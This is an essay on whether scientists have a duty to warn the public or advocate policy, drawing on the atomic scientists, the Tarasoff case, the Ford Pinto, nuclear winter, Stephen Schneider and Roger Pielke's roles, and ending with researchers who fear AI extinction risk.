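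Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *Szilard Petition*, a page by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The scientists had tried the private channels open to them without success.

### The public campaign

After Hiroshima the bomb was no longer a secret, and the scientists could address the public. Manhattan Project veterans founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn people about the weapons. According to the magazine's account of its origins, they also feared that military secrecy would let leaders draw their countries into nuclear confrontations without their citizens' full consent. This is a separate reason to warn the public. Even if officials are handling a danger competently, the people it could kill still have a claim to know what risks others are taking with their lives.

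The scientists soon recommended policies as well. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power* (1946) reported that 109 scholars from the natural and social sciences met at Harvard in October 1946 and unanimously opposed a military monopoly of atomic energy. One of their reasons was that it would harm scientific initiative, in which they had a professional interest. Two years later, Brown, Einstein and colleagues (1948) declared in *A Policy for Survival* that "no one has the right to withdraw from the world of action" when civilization faces its supreme test. This duty to act applies to everyone, so it can't depend on what physicists know.

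The best-known of these appeals was *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented at a press conference in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Speaking as human beings, whatever their nation or creed, Russell and Einstein called on scientists to meet and assess the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Russell wanted the signatories to be politically balanced so that both sides of the Cold War would accept the statement, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The nine other signatories included Joseph Rotblat, who had quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience (Physics Today, *Russell-Einstein manifesto*).

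The manifesto warned that humanity's survival was in doubt. Its resolution, reprinted in People's World's *Today in history*, urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. This is advocacy, though very general. Communists and anti-communists could both sign it because it did not say who should disarm first or who would inspect whom. In Weber's terms, the signatories were speaking at a public meeting, where anyone could answer them.

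### Bridgman's objection

One signatory, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, was a leading critic of the view that scientists bear a special responsibility for how others use their discoveries. In October 1945 he told an audience that responsibility for the bomb fell on "the government and people who called for its creation, not upon the scientist", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). The same evening he recommended handing the bomb to an international group with the right to inspect every country. His wartime measurements of how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure contributed to the design of bombs like the one used on Nagasaki, according to Jalloh's *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024).

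Bridgman's position is more consistent than it looks. He thought that understanding nature demands a scientist's full effort, so she can accept no handicaps. Holding her responsible for everything others might do with her results would, in his view, interfere with the research society hopes to benefit from. Jalloh argues that Bridgman objected to other people imposing this responsibility. A scientist could accept it voluntarily, or act on it as a citizen, as Bridgman did when he called for inspections.

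Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argues that scientists already have the same responsibilities as everyone else. Nobody may create an unreasonable risk to others, either knowingly (recklessness) or by failing to think (negligence). A man who burns brush in a dry summer is to blame if the fire spreads, even if he only wanted to clear his field. Some jobs reduce a person's ordinary duties. A defence lawyer needn't report her client's past crimes, because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. No one has a similar job of watching for dangers in a physicist's work, and anyone who did would have to supervise her at every step. Scientists who want to keep their independence must therefore watch for dangers themselves. Before the first bomb test, Hans Bethe checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and probably no one outside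 the project could have done it for him.

Douglas writes about how scientists should conduct their research, so her argument needs one more step to reach a duty to warn. If the man can't put out the fire he started, he has to tell his neighbours. A scientist who has helped create a danger she can't remove has the same duty.

A duty to warn doesn't restrict what anyone studies, and writing a warning might take a week, so Bridgman's worry about handicaps is a weak objection to it. The worry is a much stronger objection to a duty to campaign, which could take up years of a scientist's working life.

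Oppenheimer drew a similar line in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948). He famously said there that physicists "have known sin", but he thought a scientist's true responsibility is to the integrity of his science and to communicating the truths he has found. He was unsure whether the duty to communicate belonged to each scientist or to scientists collectively. He also complained that scientists could use talk of responsibility for the fruits of science as a screen for intruding, casually and ignorantly, on other people's subjects. By 1957 he seems to have asked more of scientists. In a lecture at Harvard, he said they have a responsibility to make sure that society considers the larger implications of policy decisions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Oppenheimer Stresses Scientists' Responsibilities in Policy Making*. Franck's committee had claimed nearly the same duty in 1945.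 The mathematician Jacob Bronowski similarly argued in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956) that scientists should disclose what they know and the nation should decide.

### Howard's defence of Franck

The philosopher Don Howard thinks this division asks too little of scientists. In 2014 the American Association for the Advancement of Science launched a climate website with a statement that scientists have no role in telling people what to do about climate change, but are responsible for making sure people understand what scientists know. Howard, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Has a Duty to Advocate and Act*, called this an evasion. He took the Franck Report as his model, and read it as arguing that its signatories' technical expertise itself created an obligation to act. He compared scientists to an off-duty emergency medic who sees a stranger have a heart attack. We expect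 the medic to help because she knows what to do and the other bystanders don't. Howard accepts a boundary between science and advocacy in ordinary times, but thinks scientists must sometimes cross it in extraordinary ones.

The analogy is a good argument for a duty to use one's expertise in an emergency, but it works less well for advocacy, because the medic's training covers the remedy as well as the danger. She knows how to restart a heart, and everyone present wants her to. A physicist in 1945 knew what a bomb would do to a city, but her training hadn't taught her how to persuade two hostile governments to give up the bomb.

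Howard could reply that expertise often helps to answer policy questions. Franck's committee knew enough about uranium and foreign laboratories to say that secrecy wouldn't preserve an American monopoly, which ruled out a policy that many politicians favoured. A scientist's duty to warn includes speaking up when she sees that a proposed remedy can't work, because people who rely on it are still in danger. But ruling out secrecy didn't show that a demonstration in the desert was wise. Howard also contrasts Franck with Oppenheimer, who he thinks confined scientists to technical answers to technical questions. That contrast is too simple, because Oppenheimer signed the panel's recommendation to use the bomb.

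### Tarasoff and the endangered stranger

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California had to define exactly when a duty to warn begins, which the atomic scientists never had to do.

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

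Her parents sued. American law generally imposed no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn the people it endangered. The judges relied on an exception for people with a special relationship to the dangerous person or to the victim, and held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. When a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking some other reasonable step, even if it required breaking the patient's confidentiality. The campus police were not liable because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

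The duty thus required a special relationship, a harm that the therapist could foresee, and a victim whom she could identify. Moral duties can extend beyond those for which a court would award damages, but these conditions still help show what changes when the potential victim is everyone.

The need for a special relationship changes most. It exists because courts are reluctant to make strangers responsible for each other. A researcher who helps build a dangerous technology has a closer connection to the danger than a therapist does, because the therapist didn't make her patient violent. An academic who only studies the technology has a weaker connection. Still, even a stranger who sees a driver heading for a collapsed bridge ought to shout, whatever the law requires, because shouting takes so little effort. Morally, then, the relationship mostly affects how much a person is obliged to sacrifice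 to give a warning.

The harm still has to be foreseeable. Psychiatrists had told the judges that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The majority answered that it expected only ordinary professional skill, and that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because other warnings would save lives. The argument about unnecessary warnings applies well to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, where a false alarm is also much less bad than a failure to warn. The standard of ordinary skill applies less well, because therapists had seen other violent patients, whereas nobody has experience of human extinction.

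The requirement of an identifiable victim seems to rule out a duty to warn everyone. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county sent him home without telling the neighbours, and he killed a boy within a day. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child. They also doubted that a general warning would have helped much, since parents would already be watching their children and could do little more about a vague threat.

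This reason for the requirement doesn't apply straightforwardly when everyone is in danger, because people told that a technology may kill all of humanity know that they are at risk. But it is harder for them to act on the warning. Tarasoff could have stayed away from home, whereas people can protect themselves from a danger like nuclear war only by acting together, mostly through governments. So a warning has to reach either officials who can act or enough citizens to make them act.

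### De George and the Ford Pinto

A therapist owes her patient confidentiality, and employees owe something similar to their employers. Barbour, in *Applied Science And Human Welfare*, describes a chemist whose company pollutes a stream when it could avoid doing so at a reasonable cost, and asks whether his first duty is to his employer or to the public. Richard De George, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, gave a detailed answer for engineers in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981). He thought it permissible to go public about a dangerous product if:

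1. the product will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. the engineer has reported the danger to her superiors and made her concern plain to them;
3. her superiors have done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, going as far as the board of directors if necessary.

It becomes obligatory only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong;
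5. she has good reason to expect that going public will prevent the harm.

De George's example was the Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, and in Ford's tests it leaked in rear impacts at about 20 miles per hour. Parts costing a few dollars would have made it safer. In 1978 three teenagers burned to death in Indiana after a van struck their Pinto, and the state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide. A jury acquitted the company in 1980.

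The harm was serious, as people were burning to death in collisions they might otherwise have survived. Ford's managers had the crash results, so the engineers had in a sense reported the danger, though handing over test data is weaker than saying the company shouldn't sell the car. Apparently none of the engineers took the matter to the board, so under De George's conditions they weren't yet even permitted to go public.

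The tests showed that the tank leaked, but not that the car was unacceptably dangerous. Ford could reply that it had broken no federal rule, because no standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes applied to cars of those years. De George thought that engineers had no special competence to decide how much safety a buyer should pay for, and that they couldn't have been confident that publicity would work. He concluded that they had no obligation to go public, and objected to a new myth of the engineer as moral hero.

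Later events count somewhat against his position on going public. The magazine Mother Jones attacked the Pinto's design in 1977, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars the following year. An engineer who had spoken out in 1970 might have saved lives, though she couldn't have known it.

De George's conditions also let an engineer avoid the obligation to go public by never complaining to anyone, because the obligation begins only after she has exhausted the internal channels. To prevent this, we should read the second and third conditions as duties she has once she learns of a serious danger. De George accepted at least part of this, since he thought engineers must report safety problems to management.

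De George's requirement to expect success is hardest to apply to a catastrophe that threatens everyone. A recall can fix a defective car, but no single scientist could have had good reason to expect that speaking out would prevent a nuclear war. By his test, none of the atomic scientists was obliged to go public, and almost nobody would ever be obliged to speak out about the largest dangers. It seems perverse that a duty to warn should disappear as the number of people in danger grows. A warning with a one in a thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people is worth giving if it does little harm.

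De George was strict because he was writing about employees who disclose a company's affairs against its wishes, which breaks a trust, may ruin innocent colleagues and often ends the employee's career. A scientist who tells the public what she thinks of a danger, without revealing anything confidential, causes much less of this harm. She needs good evidence, but she doesn't need to meet conditions designed to justify a breach of loyalty.

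### From warning to advocacy

The cases of the atomic scientists, the therapist and the Ford engineers suggest that a person has a duty to warn when four conditions hold. She has good reason to believe that others face a serious danger that they don't know about or underestimate. She helped create the danger or has some other special connection to it. Someone who hears her warning could do something about the danger. And she can give the warning without sacrificing too much.

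These conditions trade off against each other. The passer-by at the collapsed bridge did nothing to cause the danger and must still shout, but few people would say that she must give up her career to do it. Someone who helped design the bridge can't excuse herself so easily. Capacity is also a matter of degree. Warning voters may achieve something even when warning a government that has decided to ignore the facts may not. An expert also has less to tell the public as it learns what she knows. After August 1945 the public knew that atomic bombs existed, though physicists could still usefully explain that the American monopoly would be short.

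Where the conditions hold, they establish a duty to warn. A duty to advocate also requires that the researcher have good reason to favour a particular remedy and to think that urging it would add something to the warning. This requirement is sometimes easy to meet. For example, a chemist who reports a gas leak and knows which valve stops it should obviously name the valve.

That requirement was very hard to meet with nuclear weapons. The issue of the Bulletin that printed Oppenheimer's lecture also reported on a United Nations debate in January 1948, in which all the delegates said they wanted atomic weapons controlled. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, insisted that a ban take effect before any agreement on inspections, while others feared that nothing would follow the ban. Either order carried a risk of betrayal, and physicists had no special insight into which government was more likely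 to cheat.

After warning the public, an atomic scientist could still argue for a particular policy, as many of her colleagues did. But once the public understood the warning, other citizens had as much reason as she did to press for a policy. If she had a greater duty than they did, it was because she had helped build the bomb, or because senators were more likely to listen to her.

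## 1983 to 2010: Stephen Schneider on being effective and being honest

By 1983 it was widely known that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people. That year the astronomer Carl Sagan, famous for his television series *Cosmos*, warned of a further danger, nuclear winter, in a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. His warning started a dispute over how much doubt a scientist may leave out to make people listen. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who helped to revise Sagan's conclusions, gave the best-known answer in 1989 and had to defend it for years.

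### Nuclear winter

Sagan and four colleagues, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, calculated what would happen if a nuclear war sent huge amounts of black smoke from burning cities into the atmosphere, along with dust from explosions on the ground. The smoke would absorb sunlight and warm the air around it, while the land below went dark and cold. Their baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power used on urban or industrial targets. Light at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. Away from the coasts, land temperatures fell to −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even if the war came in summer. A war of only 100 megatons, all of it exploded over cities, was almost as bad.

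Sagan (1983) presented these results in *Nuclear Winter*, published in Parade on 30 October. More than ten million Americans received Parade, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The scientific paper came out in Science 54 days later, on 23 December.

Sagan didn't think he had been hasty. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a longer article for the policy journal Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) granted that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims do, but said that almost a hundred scientists had gone over the findings at a meeting in April. In Parade he pointed out that nobody can test a nuclear war by experiment and that scientists had underestimated the effects of nuclear weapons before. He asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that things would turn out better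 or worse than the calculations.

Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had disagreed about the same word, "conservative", in 1939, according to *Wintry Doom* (2022), Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

*Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) recounts that Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, claimed the nuclear winter results had sidestepped peer review. The authors defended their peer review, and Turco dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant, apparently wrongly. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember, according to a hostile blog post, *The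 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Sagan had thanked Rathjens, among many others, for discussing or reviewing a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* article.

Later estimates of the cooling were smaller. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, expected something closer to a "nuclear fall", though still a ruinous one. By 1990 the original five had lowered their own estimates. In *Climate and Smoke* they put the average midsummer cooling over land in the northern mid-latitudes at 10 to 20 °C, with up to 35 °C in places, compared with the drop of about 40 °C implied by the 1983 baseline. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the estimated average had fallen by about half or more.

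Waiting 54 days for Science would not have prevented any of this, because the corrections took years and depended on better models. The 1983 model included the vertical movement of smoke and heat but not how winds carry them sideways. A better complaint is that Sagan sounded surer than such a model allowed. He told Foreign Affairs readers that air circulation might reduce the temperature drop from 40 °C to 30 °C, and that he was leaving this correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that might make the cold last longer. He told Parade readers that the smoke would thin out as it spread, but he gave no figure for the correction and didn't mention the margin. He also told them there was "a real possibility" of human extinction, while the scientists' technical wording, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, was that extinction "cannot be excluded".

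Even so, most of the warning held up. Sagan had reported that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, and the 1990 range includes a drop of that size. The outlook has worsened again with this century's far better models. According to AIP, they show years of frozen summers after a full-scale war and the deaths of perhaps half of humanity.

Sagan's policy had weaker support. He wanted the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals below the level that could set off a climatic catastrophe. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) gives his target as fewer than 1,000 weapons. The policy depended on a rough threshold, which Martin notes later researchers rejected or qualified. There may have been other good reasons for deep cuts, but anyone who had accepted them because of the threshold would have lost their argument for them. Someone who had accepted only the warning would just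 have had to revise an estimate.

Governments also drew their own conclusions from the warning. The US Department of Defense decided that nuclear winter confirmed the need to prevent war by staying strong. Australia's government argued that since everyone would suffer, Australia would gain nothing by removing American bases.

The scientists had trouble avoiding policy. The organizers had ruled out policy discussion at the Washington conference that launched the findings, held the day after the Parade article appeared. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicidal for the attacker, Sagan said this was a policy question, but then answered that the attacker would have committed suicide even if the victim never fired back.

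### The Discover interview

In October 1989, Discover magazine printed an interview in which Schneider described the position of a scientist who wants the public to take global warming seriously. One short passage became notorious, and Schneider later reprinted it in full.

Schneider began by saying that scientists are ethically bound to the scientific method and in effect promise to tell the whole truth, so they must include every doubt and caveat. This requires more than not lying, since a true statement can still leave out a reason to doubt the conclusion.

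But scientists are also human beings, Schneider said, and like most people they would like to see the world a better place. For climate scientists, he said, that means working to reduce the risk of disaster. He called this a bind between two ethical demands, yet he worded the first as an obligation and the second as a wish. He also moved, without saying so, from telling people about a danger to getting them to act on it.

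Schneider then argues that reducing the risk takes broad public support, and that winning this support takes "loads of media coverage". So scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios", make simple and dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. The last of these is the worst, because it breaks the promise he started with. A scary scenario may be a fair account of what could happen, and nobody can explain the climate in a minute without simplifying it. His meaning depends on "have to", which could mean that the media force scientists to behave like this or that scientists ought to. Schneider always said he meant the former.

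Schneider said that no formula can solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. "Balance" was an unfortunate word, because it suggests that a scientist might give up a little honesty for a little more effect. He ended with "I hope that means being both", but he didn't say what a scientist should do when she can't be both.

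### The missing ending

A Detroit News editorial printed the passage with large cuts. It kept the scary scenarios and the choice between being effective and being honest, but dropped the promise to tell the whole truth, the wish to reduce the danger, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the closing hope. The careless cutting left "to do that" directly after the remark that scientists are human beings, where it referred to nothing. Blogs and newspaper columns reprinted this version for years.

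In March 1996, Julian Simon, who argued that nearly every measure of human welfare was improving, quoted Schneider in APS News, the American Physical Society's newspaper, as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and he had explained the context of his actual remarks to Simon during a television debate four months before. Simon told the editor about the mistake once the issue was in print, but by Schneider's account he went on defending a partial quotation that still lacked the ending.

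The editor gave Schneider space to reply. Schneider wrote that he had been attacking sound bites, because nobody gets enough airtime to cover all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He said he had campaigned for years against the idea that the end justifies the means.

Schneider had clearly been wronged, but his reply didn't address everything he had said in the original interview. In 1996 he explained "being effective" as presenting all the plausible threats, whereas in 1989 he had used it to mean winning coverage, partly by saying little about doubts. Someone who had read the whole interview could still object that a scientist shouldn't weigh honesty against anything. The missing ending shows that Schneider hoped to stay honest, which is a good answer to people who called him a liar but only a partial answer to this objection.

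### Schneider's remedies

Schneider's practical advice was better than the remark that made him notorious. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and often used dice, which a listener can understand in a few seconds. Natural variation in the weather is like rolling fair dice, and greenhouse gases load them. Loaded dice make hot summers more common, but it takes a long run of rolls, not one hot summer, to show that the dice are loaded.

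The comparison to dice is less useful for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there won't be a series of rolls to look at. Discussing nuclear war, Sagan called damaging the atmosphere "an experiment that can be performed once, at most".

Schneider also thought that scientists who speak in sound bites should write editorials, articles and books that explain their doubts, so that anyone who hears the short version can look them up. He thought they should tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it depends on values. They should also say whether any probability they give comes from data or from their own judgement.

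In 2001 he gave a seminar at Stanford on whether a "scientific advocate" was a contradiction in terms. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* reports three rules from it. Scientists should identify their values with help from colleagues, since they can't correct biases they can't see. They should give explicit numbers and label speculation. And they shouldn't hype. He now said researchers shouldn't use fear, which is hard to reconcile with offering up scary scenarios unless he had never meant to recommend them.

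Schneider warned at the seminar that politicians start to doubt a scientist's research when she takes a position, because they suppress evidence against their own side and assume she does the same. He thought advocacy was often worthwhile anyway, because if scientists won't explain their field briefly enough for people to listen, someone less qualified will.

Schneider seems to have followed his own advice about values. On Australian television, shortly before he died in July 2010, he said it would be irresponsible for scientists to leave out either the better or the worse cases, and that their job was only to report the risk. He added that he himself didn't take 10% risks with the planet's life-support system, and that this was a personal view based on personal values. He kept his value judgement separate from his findings, as Weber asked scholars to do, so a viewer could accept his odds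 and still decide to take the risk.

### One finding at three lengths

Schneider's advice is easier to judge with an example. Suppose that one of the scientists behind the 1990 estimate has fifteen seconds on television. She could say:

> A full-scale nuclear war could ruin harvests in countries that no bomb hit. We don't know how cold it would get, but by our best estimates it would be cold enough to cause famine.

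In a newspaper article she has room for numbers and for the history of the estimate:

> Smoke from burning cities would block out the sun. If the war came in summer, we think northern farmland would be 10 to 20 °C colder than usual, and some places would be much colder than that. A drop of 12 to 15 °C could wipe out American wheat and corn. Our first estimate, in 1983, was about twice as high or more, partly because we ignored how winds move heat and smoke. The estimate could change again.

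In a long essay or a book she can say where the doubts come from, and what she would do:

> We are fairly sure how a given cloud of soot would absorb sunlight, because we can check the physics. We are much less sure how big the cloud would be, which depends on which cities burn, how much in them can burn and how soon rain washes the soot out. In 1983 we assumed that between about 1% and 4% of the burned material would rise as smoke, and the answer is sensitive to that choice. A war without attacks on cities would make far less smoke, and one fought just after the harvest would leave more food in store. We can't work out from any of this how many weapons a government should keep. I would cut the arsenals deeply, because I don't trust any leader with them. A colleague who accepts all my numbers might trust leaders more, and think that large arsenals have kept the peace.

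Someone who saw the interview and later read the book would learn a lot, but she wouldn't find that the interview had misled her. That is a reasonable test for a short version, which may leave out nearly all the reasons for doubt as long as it gives about the right impression of how much doubt there is. In the television interview, the sentence "We don't know how cold it would get" was enough to give that impression.

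The weak point in Schneider's idea of putting the doubts in longer works is that most viewers will never read those works. Sagan had disclosed his margin of safety, but in a journal that few of Parade's readers would have seen. Longer works are useful to journalists and critics and make it harder for the author to exaggerate unnoticed, but they can't make up for a misleading sound bite.

### Is the bind real?

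If the bind is a true conflict of duties, a scientist who has only a few seconds to speak will do something wrong whatever she says. Schneider's wording doesn't establish that it is one, since he described a conflict between an obligation and a wish. But a climate scientist who knows of a danger that the public underestimates may well have a duty to warn, as the atomic scientists did, and then there is a duty on each side.

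It is less clear that she has a duty to tell the public every doubt. Specialists use the caveats in a journal article to check the work, but a television viewer can't do that. The viewer needs a roughly accurate idea of how bad the danger is and how likely. A string of caveats can even mislead, because someone who hears five in a row may conclude that the danger is imaginary, even though two of them were reasons to think it might be worse. So honesty in public mainly requires her to convey the right degree of confidence. This conflicts with a duty to warn only if people will ignore the danger unless she overstates her confidence. That may happen sometimes, but Schneider gave no evidence that it usually does.

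In 1996, Schneider blamed the bind on the sound-bite format. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a critic of how her colleagues have handled uncertainty, disagreed. On the first anniversary of his death, she argued in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* that the bind arises when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they tell reporters about their latest findings. She also pointed out that scientists no longer depend on the mass media and can write blogs.

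Even a scientist with no policy in mind has to choose what to leave out when her latest finding is frightening and the reporter wants one sentence. Curry is right, though, that wanting a particular outcome makes it more tempting to omit doubts. More space doesn't remove that temptation. Sagan had plenty of room in Foreign Affairs, but he called the case for deep cuts "apparently inescapable" even though it rested on a one-dimensional model.

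Chris Russill, a communication scholar whose paper Curry quotes at length, thought Schneider had found a way to cope with the media but had not asked how scientists could best communicate when a matter is both urgent and uncertain. Training scientists to perform well on television may entrench media habits that somebody ought to challenge.

More fundamentally, Russill doubted that scientists can settle the odds first and leave the values until later. The odds for fair dice are known, but much of the uncertainty about the climate concerns how the parts of the system affect one another, so the odds themselves depend on expert judgement. People who want early action will give that judgement a lot of weight, while people who would rather wait will ask for proof that nobody can have in advance. Following the sociologist Brian Wynne, Russill worried that experts would end up making decisions that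 belong to ordinary citizens.

This is a serious problem for Schneider's neat division between "what are the odds" and "what to do", but it is also a reason to follow his other advice more strictly. If a scientist presents an expert's guess at a probability as a measurement, citizens won't know to give it less weight or ask a different expert.

The remaining possibility is that the bind is a temptation scientists should resist. On this view, honesty limits what a scientist may do to be effective, and she has no more of a dilemma than a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth but would like a particular verdict. This seems right about deception. People who can't check a claim rely on the scientist to say how sure she is, and misleading them in a good cause still breaks Merton's norm of disinterestedness.

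The nuclear winter debate suggests that overstatement may also be bad tactics. According to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". By then the milder forecast was alarming enough to justify a warning. But this is only one case, and supporters of the arms build-up would probably have attacked Sagan no matter how carefully he spoke.

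A scientist who refuses to feign confidence and has fifteen seconds to speak must still decide which of the many true things she knows will be most useful to the audience. For that she needs practical advice like Schneider's and some willingness to be blunt. Scientists can also mislead people by understating a danger, a habit that some of them call scientific reticence.

In 2014 the climate scientist Simon Donner suggested treating science and advocacy as two ends of a continuum, along which scientists could choose a position using research on communication and some honest self-criticism. This helps correct the idea that one remark about policy turns a scientist into a campaigner. But Schneider's phrase invites people to put honesty at the science end and effectiveness at the other, and doing so would confuse the choice of how candid to be about doubts with the choice of whether to recommend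 a policy. In a television conversation in 2010, Schneider both recommended caution and was candid about the range of outcomes. A scientist who has never recommended a policy can still exaggerate a result to get on the evening news.

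## From 2007: Roger Pielke's roles for scientists in policy

Donner's continuum has only one dimension, so a scientist can only be more or less of an advocate. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the environmental studies professor Roger Pielke had already described four roles for scientists based on two dimensions, what they think democracy is and how they think science helps people make decisions. Scientists still use his names for the roles when they argue about advocacy.

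### Two questions and four roles

Pielke took his two views of democracy from American political thought. James Madison expected people to form factions that pursue their own interests and hold each other in check. In such a democracy, a scientist who wants to influence policy joins a faction and supports it with her knowledge. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought that citizens can't work out policies themselves but can choose well between alternatives that others set out. In this kind of democracy, an expert helps by making the choices clear.

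Pielke combined these with two views of how science serves policy, according to a critical review in American Scientist (2008). On the linear model, people need to get the science right before they act, and the science sometimes determines what they should do. On the stakeholder model, science that bears on policy contains value judgements, and the people who will use it should have some influence over it.

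| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison:** factions compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider:** experts clarify the choices | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Pielke illustrates the roles with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A pure scientist tells him what makes a diet healthy. A science arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers him to her favourite restaurant, and an honest broker gives him information about all of them.

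Unlike the visitor's choice, which is only for himself, a policy binds everyone. Suppose the mayor of the town with solvent in its water asks the chemist what the town should do. As a pure scientist, she would refer him to her paper on how the solvent moves through groundwater. As a science arbiter, she would ask what he needed to know, and if he wondered whether a carbon filter would bring the level below the legal limit, she would test one. As an issue advocate, she would tell him to dig a new well and repeat that advice at the council meeting. As an honest broker, she would list the town's options, including filters, a new well, a pipe from the next town and waiting, with the cost and likely solvent level for each.

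In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later summary, Pielke defines the issue advocate as someone who wants to reduce the choices, often to one, and the honest broker as someone who wants to clarify or expand them. He doubts that pure scientists exist, except perhaps briefly at the start of graduate school, because whoever pays for research expects it to be useful. Science arbiters are common, and he told a University of Colorado Boulder (2023) podcast that they include the expert committees involved in approving vaccines.

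Pielke doesn't think everyone should be an honest broker. In the last chapter of the book (2007), he calls the issue advocate's role "noble", and he tells his students that he doesn't care which role they choose, though he advises them not to hide it. He complains only that there are many advocates and few honest brokers. Under his scheme, then, scientists may campaign but have no duty to.

### Tornadoes and abortion

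Pielke argues that the best role for a scientist depends on the kind of dispute. He asks readers to imagine being in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone exclaims that a tornado is approaching. The group has to decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to live, so they need to know where the tornado is heading, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. He then asks readers to imagine the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community. Learning more embryology won't bring them to agree, because they disagree about what matters.

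Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) adds a choice of shelters to the tornado example. The basement is fairly safe, and a purpose-built shelter some way off is completely safe, but anyone the tornado catches on the way there will probably die. If the tornado is an hour away, everyone should go to the shelter, and if it is two minutes away, they should go to the basement, so a good forecast is all they need to decide where to go. In "abortion politics", people mostly use information to defend decisions they have already made.

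According to Pielke's chapter *Values* (2007), a dispute is like the tornado when people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low. A scientist can then be a pure scientist or a science arbiter, because the facts will be enough to settle what to do. If values conflict or uncertainty is high, the facts won't be enough, and a scientist who wants to take part has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. More research may not remove the need to choose. Pielke points out in *The Honest Broker* that attempts to reduce uncertainty often increase it, and that even when they succeed, people may not agree on a policy.

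A researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is likely to see her situation as similar to the one in the auditorium with the tornado. Everybody wants to survive, so she expects people to agree to stop building it once they know what she knows. If they don't agree, she explains it again with more evidence.

Some invented numbers show why this may not work. Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development would delay new medicines by ten years. To get the medicines on time, a cautious voter would accept up to one extra percentage point of extinction risk, while the parent of a sick child would accept up to eight. If the halt lowers the risk by thirty points, both want it, and if it lowers the risk by half a point, neither does. But if it lowers the risk by five points, the cautious voter wants the halt and the parent doesn't, even if they agree on every fact.

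The researcher believes the figure is thirty, so she thinks the parent would agree with her if he had the facts. If she is right about the figure, he would. But some of her colleagues think it is five or 0.5, and nobody can yet show who is correct. The situation therefore fails Pielke's test for a tornado because the uncertainty is high. If the true figure is near five, it also fails because values conflict.

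She may still be right that a tornado is coming. In comments under his post *AGU talk on science and advocacy* (2013), the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt considered an asteroid on course for Earth. He said that everyone has an interest in the planet's survival, and that it would be absurd to conclude that nobody who understood asteroids could call for a defence against this one. But nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and check each other's work. Many people also want what the AI companies are building, while nobody wants the asteroid to arrive.

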